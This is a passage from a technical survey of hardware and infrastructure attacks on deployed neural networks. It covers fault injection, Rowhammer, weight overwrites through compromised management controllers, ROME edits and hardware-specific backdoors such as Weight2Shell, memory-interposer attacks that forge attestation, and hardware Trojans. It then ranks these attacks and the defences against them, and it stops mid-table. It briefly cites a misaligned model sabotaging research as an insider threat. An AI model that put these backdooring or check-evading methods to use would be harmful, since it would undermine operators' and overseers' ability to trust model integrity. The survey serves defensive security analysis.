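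An attacker can also aim the fault at the device's protections, such as secure boot. Liu and colleagues list bypassing secure boot among the known uses of fault injection, and they cite voltage or clock attacks on a smart meter, a SpaceX Starlink terminal and the Nintendo Switch. If a glitch makes the device skip its signature check, the attacker can install any model they like. For a thief or an owner who wants lasting control, the boot check is usually a better target than the network, because the attacker needs to succeed only once instead of once for every wrong answer.

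For an attacker who wants to leave no trace, injecting a fault in the network makes more sense than replacing the model. An investigator can find a replaced model by comparing the installed software with the manufacturer's copy. After an electromagnetic pulse on the Intel stick, reloading the model removes the evidence. LATCH leaves the backdoor in the weights, but those weights match the copy that the owner received. A laser attack is less discreet because it leaves the chip's package cut open.

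Even an electromagnetic attack requires close access. The coil was a quarter of a millimetre from the chip in the Intel experiment and one millimetre away in the test of number formats. Both experiments used exposed chips, so neither shows that a pulse would work through the closed case of a camera or lock.

The objection that an attacker could simply replace the device's software is weakest when the attacker owns the device and wants to learn about the manufacturer's model, because replacing the software would reveal nothing about it. If every unit has the same weights, recovering them from one unit exposes the weights of all of them. CEA's *Tighter AI requirements call for new safety and security assessment tools* describes how an attacker can discover a protected model's parameters by comparing its answers with and without faults.

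Dumont and colleagues simulated a simple version of this attack with the flash-memory fault, which sets a weight's top bit, the one that gives its sign, to 1. If the output changes for any test image, the bit was 0; otherwise it was probably already 1. With 500 random images, they recovered 91.9% of the top bits in a network with 109,000 parameters. They judged this enough to train a close substitute, because Rakin and colleagues had done so with bits recovered through Rowhammer. An attacker could then use the substitute to design images that mislead other units, without touching them.

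Practicing on their own device also helps an attacker fault other devices later. The attacker can learn the timing and find the sensitive spots without time pressure, and any crashes go unnoticed. Individual chips differ slightly, so the attacker may still need to do a short search on the target.

### Voltage faults without physical contact

Some voltage faults require no equipment. Modern processors let software adjust their voltage and speed to save power, and Liu and colleagues note that attackers can use these controls to cause faults remotely. In Plundervolt, an attack on Intel processors published by Murdock and colleagues, software lowered the voltage until calculations went wrong.

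Only privileged software can change these settings, so the attacker must already have root access. On most machines, root access would also let them overwrite the weights directly. The exception is a model inside a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that the processor protects even from the operating system. Undervolting might corrupt such a model even though the attacker can neither read nor edit it.

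The evidence for software undervolting attacks comes from targets other than machine-learning models. According to Hommes and colleagues, fault attacks on trusted execution environments have aimed to extract cryptographic keys or gain privileges. Ruining the accuracy of an 8-bit model could be harder, since the model tolerates a few random errors. If the attacker's program runs on the same core, it also has to keep working at the lower voltage. Intel responded to Plundervolt with updates that let a machine's owner block software control of the voltage.

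An attacker who shares a field-programmable gate array (FPGA) with the victim may not need root access to cause voltage faults. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits the user can rearrange, and some companies use FPGAs to run neural networks. Two customers with circuits on the same FPGA share its power supply. One can build circuits that suddenly draw a lot of current, which lowers the voltage for the other and causes the same timing errors as a voltage glitch.

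Deep-Dup, an attack demonstrated by Rakin, Fan and colleagues in 2021, uses voltage drops to disrupt the transfer of weights from memory to the victim's circuits, so that some weights arrive twice and replace others. The attack requires the attacker and victim to share an FPGA, but cloud providers have generally rented each FPGA to one customer at a time.

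## Firmware, memory modules and chips altered in the supply chain

An attacker with a laser or a coil has to be close to the device while it is running. Someone who tampers with a component earlier, or takes over one of the small computers inside a server, can change the model from far away. They can alter the model file before the server loads it, or attack the firmware, the built-in software that runs a server's components. They can also tamper with memory modules or circuit boards in transit or in the data centre, or with the design or manufacture of the chips.

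In most of the cases below, the attacker writes a new value and the hardware stores it as designed, without a hardware fault. Such a write can do far more than a few bit flips can.

### Writing weights instead of flipping bits

*Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026) describes an attack tested in the laboratory of Stealthium, a company that sells tools for detecting such attacks. A malicious Python module used an ordinary memory write to change a model's weights in GPU memory so that the model gave wrong answers. Such a module can run inside the program that serves the model, so it does not need root access.

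The attack used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng and colleagues published in 2022 as a way to change single facts in a language model. A layer of the model multiplies its input x by a table of weights W. ROME adds a second table to W, built from two lists of numbers u and v, and the layer's output becomes

(W + uvᵀ)x = Wx + u(v·x).

v·x measures how closely the input x matches the pattern v. ROME sets v so that v·x is large when the model is processing the chosen subject and small otherwise, and it sets u to push the output towards the new answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of these tables has 4,096 × 14,336 weights, so a single edit can change almost 59 million numbers, most of them very slightly. A Rowhammer attacker could not make that many exact changes, so TFL had to work with very few flips.

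### The model file before loading

An attacker who alters the model file doesn't need access to the server. In 2023 the company Mithril Security used ROME to make GPT-J-6B, an open language model, name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. It then uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under a name one letter different from the real developer's. On a standard test, the altered model's accuracy differed from the original's by about 0.1%, so a routine quality check would probably have missed the change.

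A digital signature from the real developer would expose this kind of substitution, but it does not show the signed model is safe. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes a language model that behaves normally on an NVIDIA A100 GPU but runs a command on a Mac with an Apple chip. Both machines load identical weights, so the file's hash is the same.

The trick relies on small rounding differences between chips. Floating-point numbers have limited precision, so the order in which a chip adds them can affect the result. In 16-bit format, for example, a computer can store 2,048 and 2,050 but not 2,049. Adding 1 to 2,048 twice gives 2,048, because each sum is rounded back down, but adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050.

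CertiK, a security firm, first trained the model to request a tool that runs commands, then trained part of the network to suppress the request. The suppression worked on the A100 but not on the Mac, because the two chips round numbers differently. An auditor who tested the model only on the A100 would have missed the request. CertiK advises testing a model on the hardware that will run it. The attack requires no fault and no change to the model after loading, since both chips round as designed.

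Attackers can also change a stored model through the software around it. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) reports that researchers used a flaw in NVIDIA's NemoClaw software to reach Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, and persistently change a model's behaviour. Reloading the model removes a Rowhammer flip but would not have undone this change. NVIDIA has patched the flaw.

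### The Eclypsium demonstration

In October 2026 the security firm Eclypsium published *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure*, a report on changing a model's weights in a server's memory after the usual checks have passed. The company's announcement, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), names NVIDIA as Eclypsium's partner in the demonstration.

*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, reports that researchers altered a model so that it gave a higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of getting medical help at once. Eclypsium says an attacker can do this in less than a minute without users noticing. That time presumably excludes breaking into the server and working out which weights to change.

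The attacker must first control either a data processing unit (DPU) or a baseboard management controller (BMC), according to *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish account of CNN's reporting. A DPU is a network card with its own processor. A BMC is a small computer on the server's main board that lets administrators control the machine remotely. Certain security settings must also be off. An attacker who controls the DPU can then read and change code and data in the server's memory.

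A DPU can do this because devices inside a server can usually read and write main memory without going through the main processor, as network cards do to deliver data quickly. The IOMMU can block such access, as it does in some of the GPU page-table attacks. Kalaycı doesn't name the settings that must be off, but the IOMMU is the obvious candidate. Schneier on Security notes that it is off by default, so a carelessly configured server could plausibly meet this condition.

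Eclypsium carried out the attack on a real NVIDIA platform. A privileged component overwrote the model's weights, without any hardware fault. Two independent hardware-security experts reviewed the findings for CNN and considered them credible. The news accounts contain little information about how well the attack worked. Kalaycı calls the increase in the Taiwan estimate significant but gives no figure, and neither he nor 何 reports how often the chest-pain advice changed or whether the model's other answers stayed accurate.

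何 reports that NVIDIA's spokesperson replied that the industry already knew about these hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory-access protections effectively block them. This is consistent with Eclypsium's account, since its attack needed the protections to be off. The practical risk depends on how many operators leave them off or configure them badly.

Eclypsium and NVIDIA both have a commercial interest in how this threat is assessed. Eclypsium's *Securing Supply Chains for GenAI Models and Hardware* promotes the company's platform as a way for data-centre operators to check NVIDIA equipment. NVIDIA has announced a security platform that it says will protect against hardware attacks.

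The report quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) lists adapters and system prompts, as well as weights, as targets in memory. System prompts are the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's question. An attacker could bias the model's answers by changing a system prompt in memory, and a check that hashes only the weights would miss the change.

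Geller quotes a warning in the report that a small change could make a coding model weaken the checks that programs use to confirm whom they are communicating with. He describes the host machine, with its operating system and drivers, as the easiest target. An attacker with root access there doesn't need a DPU or a BMC to write to the model's memory.

### How attackers reach management controllers

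Attackers have already broken into baseboard management controllers (BMCs). In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in BMC firmware made by American Megatrends and used by several server manufacturers. Anyone who could reach the controller over a network could bypass its login. In June 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added it to its list of flaws that attackers have used, the first BMC flaw on the list. In the listing, the agency did not identify the attackers or report that they had tampered with AI models.

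NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* also reports 18 vulnerabilities in AMI's firmware and nine working exploits. The researchers had no source code and worked from a copy of the firmware. Some flaws exposed stored passwords, and another let an attacker run code on the controller without logging in. The firmware also lacked several standard protections in modern software, including the randomised memory layout that makes such attacks harder.

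The team gained access to the server's operating system from the controller, without a username or password. Secure Boot was off on the test server, but the team showed that the controller could turn it off by writing to the chip that stores the server's startup settings. AMI has since patched the flaws and coordinated fixes with its customers.

The NVIDIA team did not alter a model, but an attacker with the same access to the operating system could have. The affected firmware is common across the industry, and NVIDIA's own DGX H100 AI server uses a BMC. Eclypsium warns that a backdoor in a DGX server's BMC firmware could control all the software on the machine, including language models. Because the BMC runs separately from the main operating system, reinstalling that system would not remove the backdoor.

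Many baseboard management controllers (BMCs) are easier to reach than they should be. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* describes two scans that HD Moore of the security company runZero presented in August 2026. One found 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet, of which about 46,000 (54%) had at least one of the flaws Moore had found. The other covered more than 120,000 BMCs inside company networks, and 29% had a critical vulnerability.

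These figures cover servers in general, so they don't show how many AI servers are at risk. Moore also said that many of the flaws require the attacker to log in first, although some smaller ones do not. The evidence still makes a hijacked controller a realistic starting point for an attack. An attacker on a company's internal network may be able to reach hundreds of controllers, whereas a Rowhammer attacker has to get a program onto the right machine and hope that its memory is vulnerable.

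### What confidential computing protects

Confidential computing is meant to protect a program even from the people and software that run the server. It places the program in a trusted execution environment, which can be as large as a whole virtual machine. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* lists the environment's main properties: even the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system, cannot access the protected memory; debugging tools cannot observe or change the program; and the environment can produce a signed document, called an attestation, proving that it is running the expected code.

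The system can also include GPUs. According to dotmagazine (2026), it encrypts data sent between the processor and an NVIDIA GPU, and the GPU signs its own attestation using an identity that the manufacturer burned into the chip. A company can check both attestations before it sends its weights to a rented server.

In such a system, Eclypsium's attack should fail because a compromised DPU or BMC would be outside the protected area, though it could still cut the power or stop the service. The protection also depends on trustworthy hardware. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* explains that attestation requires the vendor to endorse each device's identity before shipping it. The customer relies on that endorsement and on nobody having found a way to misuse a genuine device.

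Designers usually trust memory modules less than the processor, so the processor encrypts data before sending it to them. But commercial systems leave out some high-overhead checks that would detect old or misplaced data. Two research teams have exploited this gap with cheap equipment.

### BadRAM and a module that misreports its size

In *BadRAM*, published in December 2024, De Meulemeester and colleagues attacked AMD's confidential computing by falsifying the recorded size of a memory module. Every module has a small chip that stores its capacity for the processor to read. The researchers changed the stored value to twice the real capacity, using equipment that cost about $10.

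If a memory module has 16 gigabytes but reports 32, the processor uses an additional address bit that the module ignores, so two different addresses lead to the same cells. The processor's access rules apply to addresses, so it may forbid the operating system from touching protected data at one address while allowing access to the same data at the other, known as an alias.

The attacker needs physical access to the module only once, to change its record, and could make the change before the module reaches the data centre. They also need control of the server's main software to use the aliases. A dishonest employee of a cloud provider might have both. On some modules the record was unlocked, so an attacker with enough software privileges could change it without touching the hardware.

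At first, the attacker can see and change only encrypted data. They cannot choose a weight's new value, but ruining a model does not require that. AMD's system encrypts memory in blocks of 16 bytes, which hold eight 16-bit weights. If the attacker overwrites a block with arbitrary data, decryption produces eight essentially random numbers. In the FP16 format, a quarter of all exponents give a magnitude of at least 512 or an invalid or infinite value. The chance that at least one of the eight weights ends up this way is therefore

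1 − (3/4)⁸ ≈ 90%.

Encryption can therefore make crude sabotage easier, even though it prevents precise changes.

BadRAM's most serious result was a forged attestation. The attacker could save old encrypted data and put it back later, because the processor did not check whether the data was current. The attack used this to replace the record of what a virtual machine had loaded. A customer could therefore receive a valid attestation for a virtual machine that contained a backdoor, and then send confidential weights to that machine. The attacker could read and change those weights, as with root access on an ordinary server.

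AMD released firmware that checks for aliases when the server starts. Newer Intel systems already made a similar check. BadRAM relies on giving the processor a false description of the memory module. No memory cell fails, so tests for Rowhammer would not reveal the attack.

### Battering RAM and later attacks

A year later, some of the same researchers bypassed AMD's check. *Battering RAM*, published in 2025, uses a small circuit board, called an interposer, that sits between the memory module and its slot and costs about $50 to make. While the server starts, the board passes every signal through unchanged, so the firmware finds no aliases. After startup, the attacker flips electronic switches on the board to send some memory requests to a different address.

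On AMD systems, the attack again defeated attestation. On Intel servers with SGX, an older form of confidential computing that protects individual programs, the attacker could read and write the unencrypted contents of protected memory. Those processors used one encryption key for all protected programs, so data that the attacker captured from a victim's program decrypted correctly in the attacker's own program.

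Battering RAM works only on DDR4 memory. In *TEE.fail*, also from 2025, a different team extended this kind of attack to DDR5. They recorded the data passing between the processor and the memory, without changing any of it, and recovered the secret keys that sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected server look protected. The researchers showed that this could also undermine NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing, whose security depends partly on the processor's attestation.

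| Attack | Equipment cost | Memory | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | About $10 | DDR4 and DDR5 | Forged attestation on AMD systems |
| Battering RAM | About $50 | DDR4 | Forged attestation on AMD; access to protected data on Intel |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Stolen attestation keys |

Intel and AMD say that these products are not designed to prevent attacks on the memory connection. That limit is reasonable for a company worried about hackers on the internet, but less so for one that uses confidential computing because it doesn't trust the data centre's staff. Firmware updates stopped the original BadRAM attack, but they cannot detect an interposer that behaves normally during startup, so the operator also has to control who can open the server.

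These attacks show that an attacker could get around a barrier meant to protect a neural network, though none of them altered one. When a model runs on a data-centre GPU, its working weights are in the GPU's own memory, which an interposer on the server's main memory cannot reach. But an attacker who compromises the protected virtual machine that loads the model can change the weights before the GPU receives them.

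The same weakness affects plans to tie models to particular machines. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard proposed by the company OPAQUE. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of attestations from real chips, so it did not test the part that these hardware attacks threaten.

Documents that Edward Snowden leaked showed that the US National Security Agency intercepted network equipment on its way to customers and installed surveillance implants. An agency that can do this to a router could probably add an interposer to a server, although someone who opened the case and knew what to look for might see it.

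### Hardware Trojans

A hardware Trojan is a malicious circuit hidden in a chip. Someone could add it to the chip's design, to a component licensed from another company, or to the plans used at the factory. Chip companies often buy parts of a design from other firms and pay a separate company to manufacture the chip, so several organisations may have a chance to alter it.

Clements and Lao described hardware Trojans for neural networks in 2018. Their method adds circuits that change the outputs of a few chosen neurons when a trigger appears. In seven-layer networks that recognise handwritten digits, altering an average of 0.03% of the neurons in the fifth hidden layer was enough to make the network assign a chosen input to a chosen class. The change could not be detected from the network's answers on ordinary test images.

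Warnecke and colleagues built a more realistic example in *Evil from Within* (2023). They added a Trojan to Xilinx's commercial accelerator design for FPGAs. When the accelerator runs the targeted traffic-sign recognition model, the Trojan replaces 30 of the model's weights (0.069%) with values that plant a backdoor. The model then misreads signs that carry the attacker's trigger.

The Trojan replaces weights inside the accelerator as they travel to the circuits that use them. The file and the copy in memory stay correct, so neither the signature check nor a repeated hash of the memory would detect the change. The Trojan made the accelerator's circuit 0.24% larger and did not slow it down.

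The attacker has to know which model the chip will run, because the 30 replacement weights work only for that model. Warnecke and colleagues partly solved this problem by making the Trojan configurable, so that an attacker could load the weights after manufacture, but the attacker would then need some way to reach the device. The attack might be worth the effort against a traffic-sign camera that runs one fixed model for years. A Trojan for one particular model is much less useful in a data-centre GPU, which runs many models that change every few months.

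Some Trojans work without knowledge of the weights. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues proposed hiding one in an accelerator's memory controller. It recognises the input image from the pattern of memory accesses and lowers the model's accuracy once an image chosen by the attacker appears. CoarseHammer doesn't let the attacker choose a triggering input.

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a hardware Trojan in a commercial AI accelerator. The best-known allegation about servers is Bloomberg Businessweek's 2018 report that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to Supermicro circuit boards. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the report, and nobody has publicly produced one of the boards. Osborne (2026) reports in *AI's hidden attack surface* that counterfeit chips are entering distribution channels, so buyers can't always be sure where a chip came from. But counterfeiting is not evidence of a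 Trojan, because counterfeiters usually want to sell a cheap part as an expensive one.

The lack of confirmed cases is only moderately reassuring because few people can check. In 2023, Puschner and colleagues tested one method, which compares electron microscope images of a chip's interior with its design files. They found 37 of 40 changes across four chips. The three they missed were all in the most modern chip, which used 28-nanometre technology, and current AI accelerators have much smaller structures. The examination also destroys the chip, so a clean result for a sample doesn't prove that the chip in a particular server is clean.

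Attestation would not reveal a Trojan added to a chip at the factory. The chip would have a genuine identity and the vendor's endorsement, because the vendor would not know about the Trojan, and its signature would prove only which chip had signed.

For most operators, a hardware Trojan is among the least likely ways to lose control of a model. The attacker would need to work inside a chip company or its suppliers, perhaps years before the target model exists, and anyone who found the circuit could expose the whole operation. A government might accept the delay and risk to attack a long-lived military or industrial system. An ordinary criminal who wants to change a chatbot's answers could much more easily attack the management controller or the serving software.

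### Planning for both faults and writes

A defence designed for hardware faults may not stop an ordinary memory write. When privileged code stores a new weight, ECC memory calculates new check bits to match it, so there is no error to correct or report.

| Protection | Effect on a hardware bit flip | Effect on a plain write |
|---|---|---|
| ECC | Repairs single flips | None |
| 8-bit weights | Limit the damage from one flip | Little, because the attacker can change any number of weights |
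| IOMMU | None on flips in the model's own memory | Blocks unauthorised writes from devices, but not from the operating system |
| Confidential computing | Prevents precise changes in encrypted memory | Blocks the operating system and devices unless the attacker breaks the protection |
| Repeated hashing of the weights in memory | Detects a lasting change | Detects it unless the attacker also controls the check |

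Conversely, a company could secure its management controllers, sign its models and keep attackers from gaining root access, but still run its service on memory that an unprivileged program can corrupt with Rowhammer.

Attackers can also combine the two methods. GPUThor used bit flips to gain root access, which allows plain writes. An attacker could also do the reverse. NVIDIA notes that a BMC can change a server's firmware settings, and on many servers these include the switches for the IOMMU and ECC. Someone who took over the BMC could turn off those protections, leaving the machine open to later attacks from an ordinary account.

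After an incident, the pattern of changes can help an investigator tell which method the attacker used. Rowhammer usually leaves scattered single-bit differences between the weights in memory and the original file, and on a server with ECC it may also leave a series of corrected errors in the log. A ROME edit can change millions of weights in one layer and leave no memory errors. The pattern is not conclusive, because an attacker who can write anywhere can also flip a single bit to make the damage look like a hardware fault.

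## How a defender can rank the attacks and choose protections

A fault attack on a running model succeeds only if the attacker can complete five steps: reach the hardware, get the model's data onto memory or circuits they can disturb, cause the fault, get the effect they want, and stay unnoticed long enough to benefit. A defender can break any attack into these steps, then ask which step a protection would block and whether the same attacker has an easier way to reach the same goal.

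| Link | CoarseHammer on a shared server | LATCH on a microcontroller |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the hardware | Run a program on the victim's processor core | Alter the model before delivery and get hold of the device afterwards |
| Place the data | Have vulnerable pages free as the model loads | Position a coil or wire and find the right moment |
| Cause the fault | Hammer DDR4 that has no ECC | Fire a pulse or lower the voltage briefly |
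| Get the effect | Accuracy falls to guessing | The network gives the attacker's answer |
| Stay unnoticed | Difficult, because the service visibly fails | Easier, because the fault leaves no trace |

Breaking one link is enough to stop an attack, so the most useful protections break a link that many attacks share. Keeping strangers' programs off the machine stops CoarseHammer, DeepHammer and GPUHammer. Storing weights as 8-bit integers affects only the fourth link, and CoarseHammer bypasses this protection.

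### Why the odds don't simply multiply

A defender can multiply the probabilities of the five links to estimate the chance that the whole attack succeeds, but only if each probability assumes that the earlier links have already succeeded. Multiplying each link's overall average instead can give a badly wrong answer.

Suppose half the graphics cards in a fleet have vulnerable memory. On those cards, an attacker has a 90% chance of placing the data over a useful cell and then a 90% chance of flipping it. On the other cards, both steps always fail. Across the fleet, the attack's chance of success is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 40%. Multiplying the fleet-wide average for each step (0.45 × 0.45) gives only about 20%, because it treats the steps as independent when both depend on whether the card's memory is vulnerable.

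Multiplication can also overestimate the risk. If half of all flips do serious damage and half go unnoticed, multiplying the two fractions gives a quarter that do both. But an operator may notice every damaging flip, in which case none do both.

Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. Five independent attempts with a 40% chance each would succeed at least once about 92% of the time, but in the fleet above, five attempts on one card can't succeed more than 50% of the time, because half the cards never flip.

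Few of these probabilities are known for any real deployment, so a rough ranking reflects what is known better than a calculated percentage would. The research organisation RAND (2024) took this approach when it studied how attackers might steal model weights. It defined five levels of attacker by their resources and asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each of 38 methods was for each level. A defender can use the same method for fault attacks but can't reuse the ratings, because the study left out attacks on a model's integrity.

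### Looking for a cheaper route

A defender has to compare attacks for the same attacker, starting point and goal. Rowhammer offers little to an attacker who already has root access, but one with an ordinary account may need it to get that access.

The attacker's goal matters just as much. PrisonBreak used physical bit flips to remove a language model's refusals. If the weights are public, an attacker who only wants a model that answers harmful questions can download the model and train the refusals away on their own computer. The flips are worth the effort only if the attacker wants a particular company's service to misbehave.

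The cost of an attack also depends on the attacker. RAND warns against judging a state's capabilities by the full price of developing an attack, because a state can develop a tool once and use it many times. An attacker can partly reuse the templating and reverse engineering behind a Rowhammer attack, but must still map each memory module separately.

The highest-priority attacks are therefore those that researchers have carried out physically on the same kind of hardware, that need only the access a real attacker would have, and that give the attacker something they couldn't get in an easier way. An attack that meets only some of these conditions ranks lower, even if it needs very few bit flips.

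### A laboratory's dedicated cluster

For a laboratory that runs its own unpublished model on its own data-centre GPUs, Rowhammer ranks near the bottom, and ordinary writes through privileged software and firmware rank at the top. Outsiders can't run programs on those GPUs, and no published Rowhammer attack has produced a visible bit flip in an A100's memory. An attacker who got inside could more easily use a stolen administrator password, a hijacked management controller or an altered model file than Rowhammer.

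Altered memory modules and chips rank in between. Altering them is too slow and risky for most criminals, but a leading laboratory may face more capable attackers. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), written with security staff from AI laboratories, addresses operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

Their draft keeps the most sensitive models in enclaves with no outside network connections. The accelerators there would run only signed code and would refuse the host access to their memory, even if an attacker fully controlled the host. Blocking the host's access would remove the easiest way to overwrite weights. Requiring signed code would also make Rowhammer harder, since an attacker normally needs to run their own hammering program.

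A dedicated cluster can still run untrusted code if AI agents write and run experiments on it. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned model that tries to sabotage research as an insider threat, and they would run AI models' experiments outside the enclaves. This also keeps the agents' programs off the memory that holds the protected weights.

The laboratory can't yet buy every protection specified in the draft. NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators rely on a protected environment on the main processor to isolate their memory, and makers of commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks from their threat models. Until that changes, the laboratory has to rely on guarding the building, controlling who opens the servers and inspecting parts. The draft calls for two-person supervision in sensitive areas and for tests on a sample of accelerators before acceptance, to confirm that they reject unsigned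 code and block the host.

### An open-weight model on a shared workstation card

Rowhammer ranks higher for a company that serves a downloaded 16-bit model on an RTX A6000 and takes turns on the card with other users. Researchers have demonstrated every technical step of the attack on this hardware, and the attacker starts with the same kind of account that legitimate users have. Patching the driver and the serving software blocks some easier attacks, which leaves Rowhammer as one of the more direct options.

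The page-table attacks rank first because they can give the attacker control of the whole machine. A single flip in a 16-bit weight, as in GPUHammer, comes next. TFL's attack, which forces one chosen false answer, ranks well below both because the evidence for it almost certainly comes from simulation.

The company's best option is a GPU it doesn't share. If it has to share one, it should turn on ECC and the IOMMU and watch the error logs, although GPUThor defeated both ECC and the IOMMU in one experiment. Converting the model to 8 bits would help only against flips in the weights. The company should also sign the model, because swapping the file is much easier than hammering the memory.

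These priorities assume that the company doesn't fully trust the other users. If they are all employees running the company's own software, the first step of the attack is much less likely to succeed, and a malicious software package becomes the most likely way in.

### A microcontroller in a product anyone can buy

Anyone can buy a smart lock or camera and take it apart. *Laser Fault Injection Against Embedded Neural Network Model* (Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues, 2022) points out that embedding a network in a device gives an attacker physical access to it. Such a device usually has no DRAM, the memory that Rowhammer attacks, so a defender can leave Rowhammer out of the ranking.

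An unlocked programming port ranks first and a glitch that gets past secure boot ranks second, since either can give an attacker lasting control. Faults aimed at the network while it runs rank third, and laser attacks rank last for most products.

The order is different for a competitor who wants to copy the model, because replacing the software would reveal nothing about the model. A maker whose main asset is the model should therefore give more attention to laser faults that expose the weights.

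The maker can run the boot check and the final decision twice and compare the results, as Hommes and colleagues did for a single operation. Repeating only the few critical operations adds little overhead. For a lock, requiring a second proof of identity would also limit the harm from a single wrong answer.

### What the protections cost and how researchers tested them

| Protection | Link it breaks | Cost | Test against an attacker who knows of it |
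|---|---|---|---|
| Separate hardware for each customer | Reaching the hardware | Unused capacity | Does not rely on secrecy |
| ECC with error-count alarms | Causing the fault, staying unnoticed | About 6% of the memory on an A6000, and some speed | Attackers have got past ECC; alarms are less tested |
| Repeated hashing of weights | Staying unnoticed | 2.4 to 206 milliseconds per check in BridgeHammer's tests | No published test among these attacks |
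| Signing and attestation | None after loading, but prevents file swaps | Not measured | Attackers with physical access have forged attestations |
| ObfusBFA | Placing the data | About 7% slower | Yes, in simulation |
| BARE-AI | Getting the effect, staying unnoticed | About 10% slower, and needs new circuits | Yes, in simulation |

Separate hardware is the simplest protection to reason about, because it works even if the attacker knows everything about it. Its cost depends on how busy the card is. A company that uses a card 30% of the time and stops sharing it pays for the whole card, or about 3.3 times as much per hour of use. Dividing a card into partitions would cost less, but GPUHammer didn't test this.

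For error correction (ECC), the A6000 appears to store one check byte for every 16 bytes of data, which would take nearly 3 of its 48 gigabytes. By Rahaman and colleagues' formula, correcting t flips takes up to about t × log₂ n extra bits, where n is the length of the block including those bits. Correcting three flips in 64 bits of data would therefore take about 21 extra bits, a third more memory. Standard ECC still removes the isolated flips that most published attacks depend on, although Rahaman and colleagues argue against relying on ECC because stronger correction needs so much memory.

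A defender can add an alarm to ECC that flags a burst of corrected errors as a possible attack instead of a failing chip. It is unclear how well this would work against an attacker who hammers memory slowly to keep the error count low.

**Hashing.** Each check takes 206 milliseconds, so hashing a model once a minute would take about 0.3% of the time, even if the service paused for it. An attacker who knew the schedule could change the model just after a check and have almost a minute before the next one. It would be hard for them to hide the change by reversing it before then, because a Rowhammer cell flips in only one direction.

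As Chen and colleagues note, companies increasingly compile models into programs, so the operator should hash the code and libraries as well as the weights. Hashing still misses faults that last for only one read.

**Signing and attestation.** *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a checkpoint that a model must pass before deployment. It checks signed statements about how the developer trained and packaged the model, and each statement applies only to a file with exactly the same bytes as the one it was issued for. The checkpoint admits the model, blocks it or sets it aside for a person to examine. The paper gives no measured costs or results. Tan and colleagues don't claim that the checkpoint would stop every attacker who adapts to it, and they accept that it can miss a subtle backdoor in a properly signed model.

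**ObfusBFA** moves the vulnerable bits to unpredictable places. It adds dummy layers and neurons to the model and dummy instructions to the code, so an attacker's prepared list of bit positions no longer matches. In tests by Yan and colleagues, ten chosen bit flips cut an unprotected ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.8% to 0.1%, while the protected version stayed at 75.9%. The dummy instructions also stopped the known attacks on compiled models and shared libraries, and in most cases slowed the service by less than 5%.

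The informed attacker knew the method but not the random positions, so flipped every bit near each original target. Accuracy fell by at most about nine percentage points. Attacks aimed at a chosen answer had a success rate of at most 22.9%, compared with 99.8% without the defence.

This assumes that a random flip is nearly harmless, which is much safer to assume for 8-bit weights than for 16-bit ones. CoarseHammer, which was not among the six attacks tested, doesn't need an exact position either. Yan and colleagues also suggest relaunching the service with a new layout about every ten minutes. That would make an old list useless, but each launch could give a CoarseHammer attacker another chance to influence where the model's data goes.

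**BARE-AI** detects attacks from statistics for each layer, such as how many outputs are zero. Counters in the accelerator record these statistics, and a small classifier flags unusual patterns. If it detects a damaged layer, BARE-AI resets the most extreme weights to that layer's average. Rahaman and colleagues report that it detected about 98% of attacks on several image classifiers but 74% of those on the language model BERT-Large. When the attacker chose bit flips to keep the statistics normal, it still detected about 94% of attacks on two image models.

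False alarms may be a bigger problem than missed attacks. The false-alarm rate was about 3% to 4% in most of the tests. If that rate applies to each input, as the paper's algorithm implies, a service that answers 100,000 requests a day would get at least 3,000 false alarms daily. An operator couldn't stop the service for each one, so they would need to wait for several alarms in a row before stopping it.

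The repair results are harder to trust. In one test, 100 flips cut a ResNet-18's accuracy from 93.1% to 29.3%, and repair raised it to 46.9%. Another table in the paper shows the same accuracy after the attack for this model but a "recovery accuracy" of 94.1%, higher than the undamaged model's accuracy. The two tables probably use different measures. For Llama-3.2-1B, repair raised accuracy only from 22% to 27%.

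Rahaman and colleagues also measured detection with a large set of classifiers running in software, but they based the hardware overhead on a much smaller network designed to fit on the chip. They don't show that the small network detects attacks as well as the large set does. BARE-AI is a design for future accelerators, so an operator can't add it to an existing card.

According to Yan and colleagues, other model-level defences also reduce performance: NeuroPots slows a model by 9.7% and lowers its accuracy by 1.4%, and storing some weights as single bits lowers accuracy by about 4%. Few operators would accept these losses before trying ECC or a separate machine.

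### Stating the attacker's budget

Tests of model-level defences often let the attacker flip bits until the model's accuracy is no better than guessing, then report the number of flips. *A Closer Look at Evaluating the Bit-Flip Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (Hector, Moëllic and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is misleading, because real attackers can cause only a limited number of faults and may be satisfied well before accuracy falls that far.

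They trained five copies of each of two image classifiers, changing only the random starting point, and attacked each copy five times in simulation. For each classifier, the table shows the range of the five copies' average results.

| Accuracy the attacker wants to reach | Flips for ResNet-20 | Flips for VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|
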